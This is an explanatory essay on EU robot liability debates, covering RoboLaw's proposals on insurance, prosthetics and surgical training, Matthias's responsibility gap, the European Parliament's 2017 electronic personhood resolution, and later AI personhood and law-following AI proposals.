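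Liability did not stop Waymo, even in the United States, where people sue manufacturers more readily than in Europe. This weakens the concern in the 2017 paper that strict liability could prevent the technology from developing. Liability may still have delayed Waymo, though, and a company without such a wealthy parent might not have been able to take the same risk. Waymo's cars are now far safer than the average driver. Schellekens would expect this if the company had waited longer than necessary to launch, but the cars may have improved since the service began.

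Waymo also differs from the private owners the RoboLaw researchers mostly imagined, who would insure cars that somebody else had made. It develops the driving system and runs the taxi service, so if it has to insure its fleet, it will pay the premiums and also be able to prevent crashes. Compulsory insurance therefore need not weaken the incentive to make robotaxis safer.

### Why one faulty hand is so hard to insure

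A robotic hand picks up biological signals from its wearer, and a computer translates them into commands for the motors in the fingers. If the grip suddenly opens, the wearer may drop and break a glass, or several people may die if the wearer is driving. The manufacturer cannot know what the hand will be doing when the fault occurs. Leenes and colleagues conclude that the possible harm is nearly unlimited and extremely hard to estimate in advance.

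Bertolini illustrated the problem with Christian Kandlbauer, an Austrian who had lost both arms and wore two prostheses, one of which responded to signals from his nerves. He had permission to drive a specially adapted car, and died after a crash in 2010. Bertolini argued that somebody might have to find out whether the prosthesis had failed, which could be very difficult, though he did not claim that it had.

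Few people need such a hand, so an insurer has few customers among whom to spread the cost of an accident. An accident costing €1 million adds €1,000 per hand if 1,000 people wear that model, but €10 per car if the cost is spread across 100,000 cars. Bertolini therefore expected manufacturers to struggle to find insurance and proposed a public fund instead. The fund would cover any accident involving the prosthesis unless somebody caused it deliberately or it had an unrelated cause. Producers would contribute a tax or a percentage of the sale price, and the state might add a subsidy. In return, users could not sue the producer of a certified device.

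Victims would be paid faster and would not have to prove a defect, though Bertolini acknowledges that such funds normally pay less than courts award. The 2017 article supports an exemption more cautiously, saying that prostheses "may call for" one because of their high social benefits.

Bertolini's legal argument relies on the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the EU has ratified. Article 4 commits governments to promote the development and availability of assistive technology. He made the same argument in *Robotic prostheses as products enhancing the rights of people with disabilities* (2015). The convention gives lawmakers a good reason to help this industry, but it does not oblige them to grant an exemption. It also protects the wearers, who would lose the right to sue under one.

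An exemption may also fail to address the main obstacle to getting a robotic prosthesis. Morachioli and colleagues report that many patients go without one because their health insurance will not pay for it. They also mention that American regulators had approved one bionic arm, the DEKA, for sale, so the prospect of lawsuits had not kept every such device from being approved. If price is the main obstacle, a subsidy would help patients more directly and let them keep their legal claims. The exemption also depends on good safety standards, and in 2014 the main standards bodies had none specifically for robotic prostheses.

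### Training surgeons before they operate

With the da Vinci surgical system, the surgeon sits at a console, and a computer filters out hand tremor and can scale down the surgeon's movements. Using the system takes skills that ordinary surgery does not teach. The surgeon must work from a three-dimensional image and control instruments that move in seven ways, without properly feeling how firm the tissue is.

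Leenes and colleagues found that EU law regulated the da Vinci surgical robot but not the surgeon's skill in operating it. The directive on medical devices treated the robot much like scissors and scalpels, and required no special qualifications of the surgeon. According to Bertolini, any doctor whose hospital had the robot could decide to use it, even without previous experience.

In 2017, Leenes and his co-authors considered it more appropriate to require surgeons to train in advance than to rely on malpractice claims, and the surgeons whom RoboLaw interviewed agreed. A surgeon who might have to pay for a botched operation has a reason to practise first, but Leenes and his co-authors think this may not be enough, because the patient may be dead by the time the claim begins. Claims are also a slow way to decide how much training is enough, because without an agreed standard a court has to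 work out after the accident what a competent surgeon using a robot should have known.

American patients had already sued the da Vinci's manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, over surgeons' training. In 2013 a jury in Washington State rejected a claim that the company had failed to prepare a surgeon whose patient died. The state's supreme court overturned that verdict in 2017, because the jury should also have considered whether the company had adequately warned the hospital. So after years of litigation, it was still unclear how much responsibility the manufacturer shared with the surgeon and the hospital for safe use of the machine. Guerra (2021) also draws on the American cases to examine what duties producers have to patients beyond supplying a working machine.

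Bertolini proposed a European certificate for surgeons. To earn it, they would attend lectures, practise on a simulator, take part in robot-assisted operations and pass an exam. They would renew it by taking further courses. The idea had a precedent in the United States, where trainees specialising in keyhole surgery had needed a standard qualification since 2009. Intuitive Surgical and the US Department of Defense had also chosen ten institutions to develop a training programme for robotic surgery.

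Training cannot prevent every accident, because the da Vinci's wires can break and its instruments can lock. Leenes and colleagues say critical failures appear to be rare. They give no figures on how many injuries better training would prevent, and they admit it is hard to tell from the lawsuits alone whether surgical robots are a special case. The argument for a certificate is still strong, because the surgeon controls every movement and a course is a small burden compared with a death.

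For accidents that the machine does cause, Bertolini wanted to limit patients' right to sue the manufacturer directly. He feared they would blame the robot for surgeons' mistakes, because product liability does not require proof of carelessness. Patients would instead sue the surgeon for malpractice or the hospital for a mechanical failure, and the hospital could reclaim the money from the manufacturer. He also wanted patients to have access to the da Vinci's recordings of the commands it received, which neither they nor the hospital could normally see. Without those recordings, a patient may be unable to tell whether to sue the surgeon or the hospital.

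## Should a robot be a legal person, or must people answer for it?

Under all the RoboLaw proposals, an injured person would get compensation from a person, a company or a fund that people and companies pay into. Some philosophers and politicians have doubted that this can work once machines learn for themselves, because there may be nobody who could have prevented the accident. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several remedies, including legal personhood for the most advanced robots. Leenes instead asked how engineers can build robots that comply with the law.

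### The responsibility gap

The best-known version of the doubt comes from Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument has four premises:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for an event only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to act differently.
2. A machine that goes on learning while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
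3. Often nobody can supervise the machine either, because it works too fast or has information that its operator lacks.
4. Society will not give such machines up, since simpler ones cannot do the same work.

Matthias concludes that machines will cause more and more harm for which it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible. He calls these cases the responsibility gap.

Control over an ordinary object passes from its maker to its user. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is responsible, because everyone knows what a candle does. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user could not have expected it. More complicated machines come with a manual explaining what to expect, but Matthias thinks nobody can write one for a machine that changes its own behaviour.

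One of his examples is a lift in an office tower that learns by trial and error how to keep waiting times short. It leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually reach the shortest possible waiting times overall, but could not have predicted this delay. The delay is not evidence of bad workmanship either, because a machine that learns this way has to make some errors.

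Matthias applies his first premise to both moral and legal responsibility, but in law it fits only fault liability, because strict liability has never required control over the particular accident. He also gives the example of a NASA technician who steers a rover into a hole during a Martian sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is to blame, and everybody shares the cost through taxes or insurance. An insurer could treat the lift the same way. Matthias objects that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts running close to their best performance, does not settle who is responsible for one bad delay, which is true, but an insurer needs only the statistic.

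He concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without proper warning of its dangers. If so, the manufacturer has much of the control that he thinks is missing. In another of his examples, a robot dog discovers that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child. The manufacturer could not have foreseen that particular collision, but it could have foreseen that a dog free to change its gait would sometimes hit things, and it could have limited the dog's speed. So when a danger is foreseeable in general, there may be someone to blame for the harm as well as someone to pay for it.

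### What compensation leaves open

A harder case is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in places without an experienced pathologist. Its makers designed it to miss as few cancers as possible, which means more false alarms. A healthy patient diagnosed with cancer may suffer greatly before anyone discovers the mistake. A fund could pay for needless treatment and lost wages, but the patient may also want an explanation from someone who is obliged to give one.

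Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four gaps. There may be nobody to blame for the harm, nobody who can explain it to the victim, and no official who can account for it to the public. The people who build and use the machine may also stop feeling obliged to prevent harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject purely legal or purely technical solutions. Insurance alone closes none of these gaps, and it could widen the last one if developers start to see accidents as the insurer's responsibility.

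Having no one to blame is the least worrying of the four, since that is the right result when everybody took proper care. Having no explanation is worse because companies can often prevent it, for example by keeping logs and having staff who can interpret them. Making the diagnostic program a legal person would give the patient a new defendant but no explanation, since the developers would still be the people who understood the program.

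### Building the law into the robot

In *Laws on Robots, Laws by Robots, Laws in Robots* (2015), Leenes and Federica Lucivero took up the more practical problem of making a robot's own behaviour lawful, in addition to regulating the people who build and use it. A hospital robot should not interrupt a mourning family, and a street-sweeping robot has to observe the traffic rules. They argue that designers and regulators should ensure such behaviour through the robot's design, and they work the idea out for automated cars. This approach applies techno-regulation to the robot as well as to its user, and it does not require deciding whether the robot is a person.

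Leenes and colleagues returned to the idea in 2017 and were more worried about its drawbacks. A rule built into software is very effective because nobody can choose to break it, but it may lack legitimacy. Film companies, for instance, divided the world into regions and built the division into DVD players, though no parliament had voted for it. A legislature did make the traffic rules built into a driverless car, but people may still forget that a rule exists if they never have the chance to disobey it, and they lose some of the freedom to do right for their own reasons. Leenes and colleagues describe a smart home for a man with dementia in which the cooker switched itself off after a while but he could override it, which kept him safer and left him some control.

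Many legal rules are also too vague to program. An engineer could program a care robot to blur faces in its camera images, but European data protection law depends on open-ended concepts such as freely given consent. The engineer would have to decide whether an elderly patient must consent to each significant decision or only once, when somebody sets up the robot.

Leenes and his five co-authors also dispute a remark about Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the fictional rules under which a robot must not injure a human being. The remark, from a European Parliament report, is that until robots become self-aware, these laws are directed at designers, producers and operators, because nobody can convert them into machine code. Leenes and his co-authors find it unclear whether this covers only Asimov's laws or legal norms in general, and they call the second reading "unsustainable". A car with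 right-hand driving fixed in its software could not enter Britain, so it must be able to switch to the local rules. Their objection to the broad reading is sound, but the narrow reading is more natural. The phrase about self-awareness was in the Parliament's draft of May 2016, but members removed it before adopting the final text.

The 2017 article says very little about robots as persons beyond remarking that they might one day acquire legal capacity. A footnote to that remark lists Matthias among several writers on the subject, but the article does not take up his argument. It says more about implants, which blur the line between persons and things by making a thing part of a person. Neil Harbisson, for example, has an antenna fixed in his skull that turns colours into sound. The article suggests that such a device may deserve the legal protection of the body, so that an office could not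 normally make him switch it off and the police could not search it as they would a phone. The antenna would be protected as part of Harbisson, not as a person in its own right. The article does not discuss electronic persons, so Leenes's co-authorship is not evidence that he was for or against them.

### What the Parliament asked for

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the resolution that made electronic persons famous, is more cautious than its reputation suggests. Members adopted it on 16 February 2017, by 396 votes to 123 with 85 abstentions according to EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017). The Parliament's online summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives the vote as 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions. The Commission could refuse the Parliament's requests but had to give reasons.

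Members stated that for now "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot", and asked the Commission to study several options. Producers or owners of certain robots might have to buy insurance, and a fund could pay victims where there was no insurance. Contributors to a fund might receive limited liability in return. Each robot would have a number in an EU register, and anyone dealing with the robot could look up its fund, the contributors and any limit on claims for damaged property. The final option was to give at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, "in the long run", the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

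Electronic personhood appears only in that list of options to study. In an annex setting out what it wanted in the directive, the Parliament recommended registration, compulsory insurance and a fund, but not electronic personhood. The Commission could therefore have followed the annex in full without making any robot a legal person.

The European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016), for which Mady Delvaux was responsible, went further than the adopted text. It would have given electronic persons "specific rights and obligations" and allowed a robot's fund to receive investments, donations and payment for the robot's services. Under the draft, the more a robot could learn, the less responsibility other parties would bear, so a courier could have reduced its share of the blame by buying a less predictable parcel robot. The adopted text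 instead gives whoever trained the robot more responsibility as the robot's autonomy increases, and so a reason to train it well.

Even in 2016, Delvaux did not consider personhood urgent. She told Weng that self-driving cars and drones came first and that an "e-personality" could be an option later. In the debate before the vote, she stressed that nobody intended to treat robots as human beings (Kalogeraki, 2017, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*).

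### How much came from RoboLaw?

The Parliament's legal affairs committee set up its working group on robots in January 2015, four months after the RoboLaw workshop that Delvaux credited. The committee had also requested Bertolini and Palmerini's (2014) paper for the workshop. Several RoboLaw themes recur in the resolution, including compulsory insurance, compensation funds, minimum qualifications for surgeons who use robots, and the UN disability convention as a reason to promote assistive technology. Other experts also advised the working group, so the overlap alone does not prove where each idea came from.

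The Parliament's reasoning differed from RoboLaw's. Members considered electronic persons because, they claimed, traditional liability rules would not suffice for a robot that makes autonomous decisions and whose learning makes it unpredictable. RoboLaw's liability lawyers thought this mistaken. Bertolini had rejected the argument in 2013, and Leenes and colleagues rejected it again a month after the vote. Members also wanted a common definition of "smart autonomous robots", although RoboLaw had declined to treat robots as one legal category. They included Asimov's laws in their general principles, whereas Bertolini had explained on Robohub that the project did not try to develop or replace them. RoboLaw still helped to put robots on the Parliament's agenda and probably supplied some of the remedies.

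### What would personhood add to insurance?

In Robohub's *The legal issues of robotics* (2017), published seven weeks after the vote, Bertolini suggested that the question of robot personhood might be a non-issue. He saw no basis for the claim that robots have become beings that deserve personhood, but he took it more seriously as a practical device. A company has no mind, but treating it as a legal person lets many people own property, make contracts and face lawsuits under one name.

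Making a robot a legal person could be useful in the same way. Suppose the parcel robot's manufacturer, its software supplier and the courier each pay into an account that belongs to the robot. The injured pedestrian sues the robot and receives the money, and the three companies argue about their shares afterwards. But compulsory insurance achieves this too if the insurer has to pay first. The register would identify the insurer, and the fund would cover uninsured robots. Lawmakers could even limit the contributors' liability without making the robot a person, as the Parliament's list of options shows.

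Personhood could also leave the pedestrian worse off. Suppose the courier turns each robot into a separate legal person owning €20,000, and one causes injuries costing €300,000. If the robot alone is liable, the pedestrian loses €280,000 while the courier keeps its profits. The Parliament did not want damages for personal injury limited merely because a machine had caused it, but a right to full damages is worth little if the defendant can't pay them. A legislature could solve this by requiring €1 million of insurance per robot. The pedestrian would then receive the full €300,000, but the same insurance would pay that even if the robot were not a legal person.

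Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the liability shield a central objection to legal personhood for robots in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They accept that a legislature can make almost anything a legal person and can give it only some rights and duties. But they worry that people would use robots to escape their own obligations, while victims would face a defendant that no court could effectively punish. Something similar happened with the International Tin Council, an international organisation with its own legal personality. It ran out of money in 1985, and Britain's highest court later ruled that its creditors could not sue the governments that had set it up.

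In April 2018 more than 150 European experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics published an open letter against electronic personhood. The letter considered three models. If robots were persons like humans, they would acquire human rights such as dignity. If they were persons like companies, they would need humans to represent and direct them. A trust, in which one party manages property for another, would also need a human in charge. The point about companies is a good reply to anyone who hopes that personhood will remove the need for humans. It is a weaker reply to Bertolini, who compares robots to companies precisely because there are people behind them.

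Ugo Pagallo, a legal philosopher in Turin, separates legal personhood from legal agency. A machine may be able to make a contract that binds someone else without having any rights itself. His model is the Roman slave, who was not a legal person but could trade with a sum set aside by the master, called the *peculium*. Creditors could generally claim from the master up to that sum. A modern owner could likewise give a trading program a fixed budget and be liable only up to that amount. This seems sensible for contracts, because a business can check the budget before dealing with the program. But a pedestrian whose wrist is broken by a parcel robot never agreed to deal with it, so there is no comparable reason to limit the claim.

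### From electronic persons to software agents

The Commission did not take up the proposal. Its AI strategy of 25 April 2018 did not mention electronic persons but promised guidance on product liability. An expert group it had appointed concluded in 2019 that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for liability purposes, because their risks can generally be attributed to existing persons. In October 2020 the Parliament itself agreed that AI systems did not need it. Members instead proposed strict liability for the operators of high-risk systems, with compulsory insurance and a ceiling of €2 million for death or injury. That proposal did not become law either, and the liability rules the EU has since adopted still hold people and companies liable. Some American states have gone further and ruled out legal personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024.

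Academics have continued the debate, with more attention to software. The Parliament had defined a smart robot as having "at least a minor physical support", so a program that trades or negotiates online would have fallen outside the definition. A commentary from the Oxford Martin School criticised this unequal treatment of robots and software at the time. The unequal treatment matters more now that companies use software agents for long tasks with little supervision.

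Some recent defenders of personhood are not mainly concerned with compensation. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose letting very capable AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, arguing that these systems would then have more to gain from trading with people than from fighting them. The argument depends on AI systems having goals of their own and responding to incentives, which a parcel robot need not do. Joel Leibo and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), are closer to Bertolini. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can separate, so an AI agent could, for example, face sanctions for breaking a contract without anyone first deciding whether it is conscious.

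In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. They want developers to design agents that refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to. Leenes and Lucivero proposed something similar for robots a decade earlier, and both proposals have difficulty with vague rules. Designing agents this way could prevent some harm, whereas an electronic person would only pay for harm afterwards.

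Legal personhood would make the most difference where an AI agent has money but no identifiable owner. The American lawyer Shawn Bayern has argued that company law may already let a program act much like a legal person. Someone sets up a limited liability company whose operating agreement requires it to act as a program decides, then withdraws, leaving the company with no members. It is uncertain whether courts would accept this. If they did, the program would in effect have a company's power to own property and make contracts, without the insurance or public register that the European Parliament wanted. A legislature could respond by writing rules for ownerless agents, or by making the person who launched the program responsible for keeping it insured. The second option fits RoboLaw's approach better, because that person can still decide whether to launch the program.
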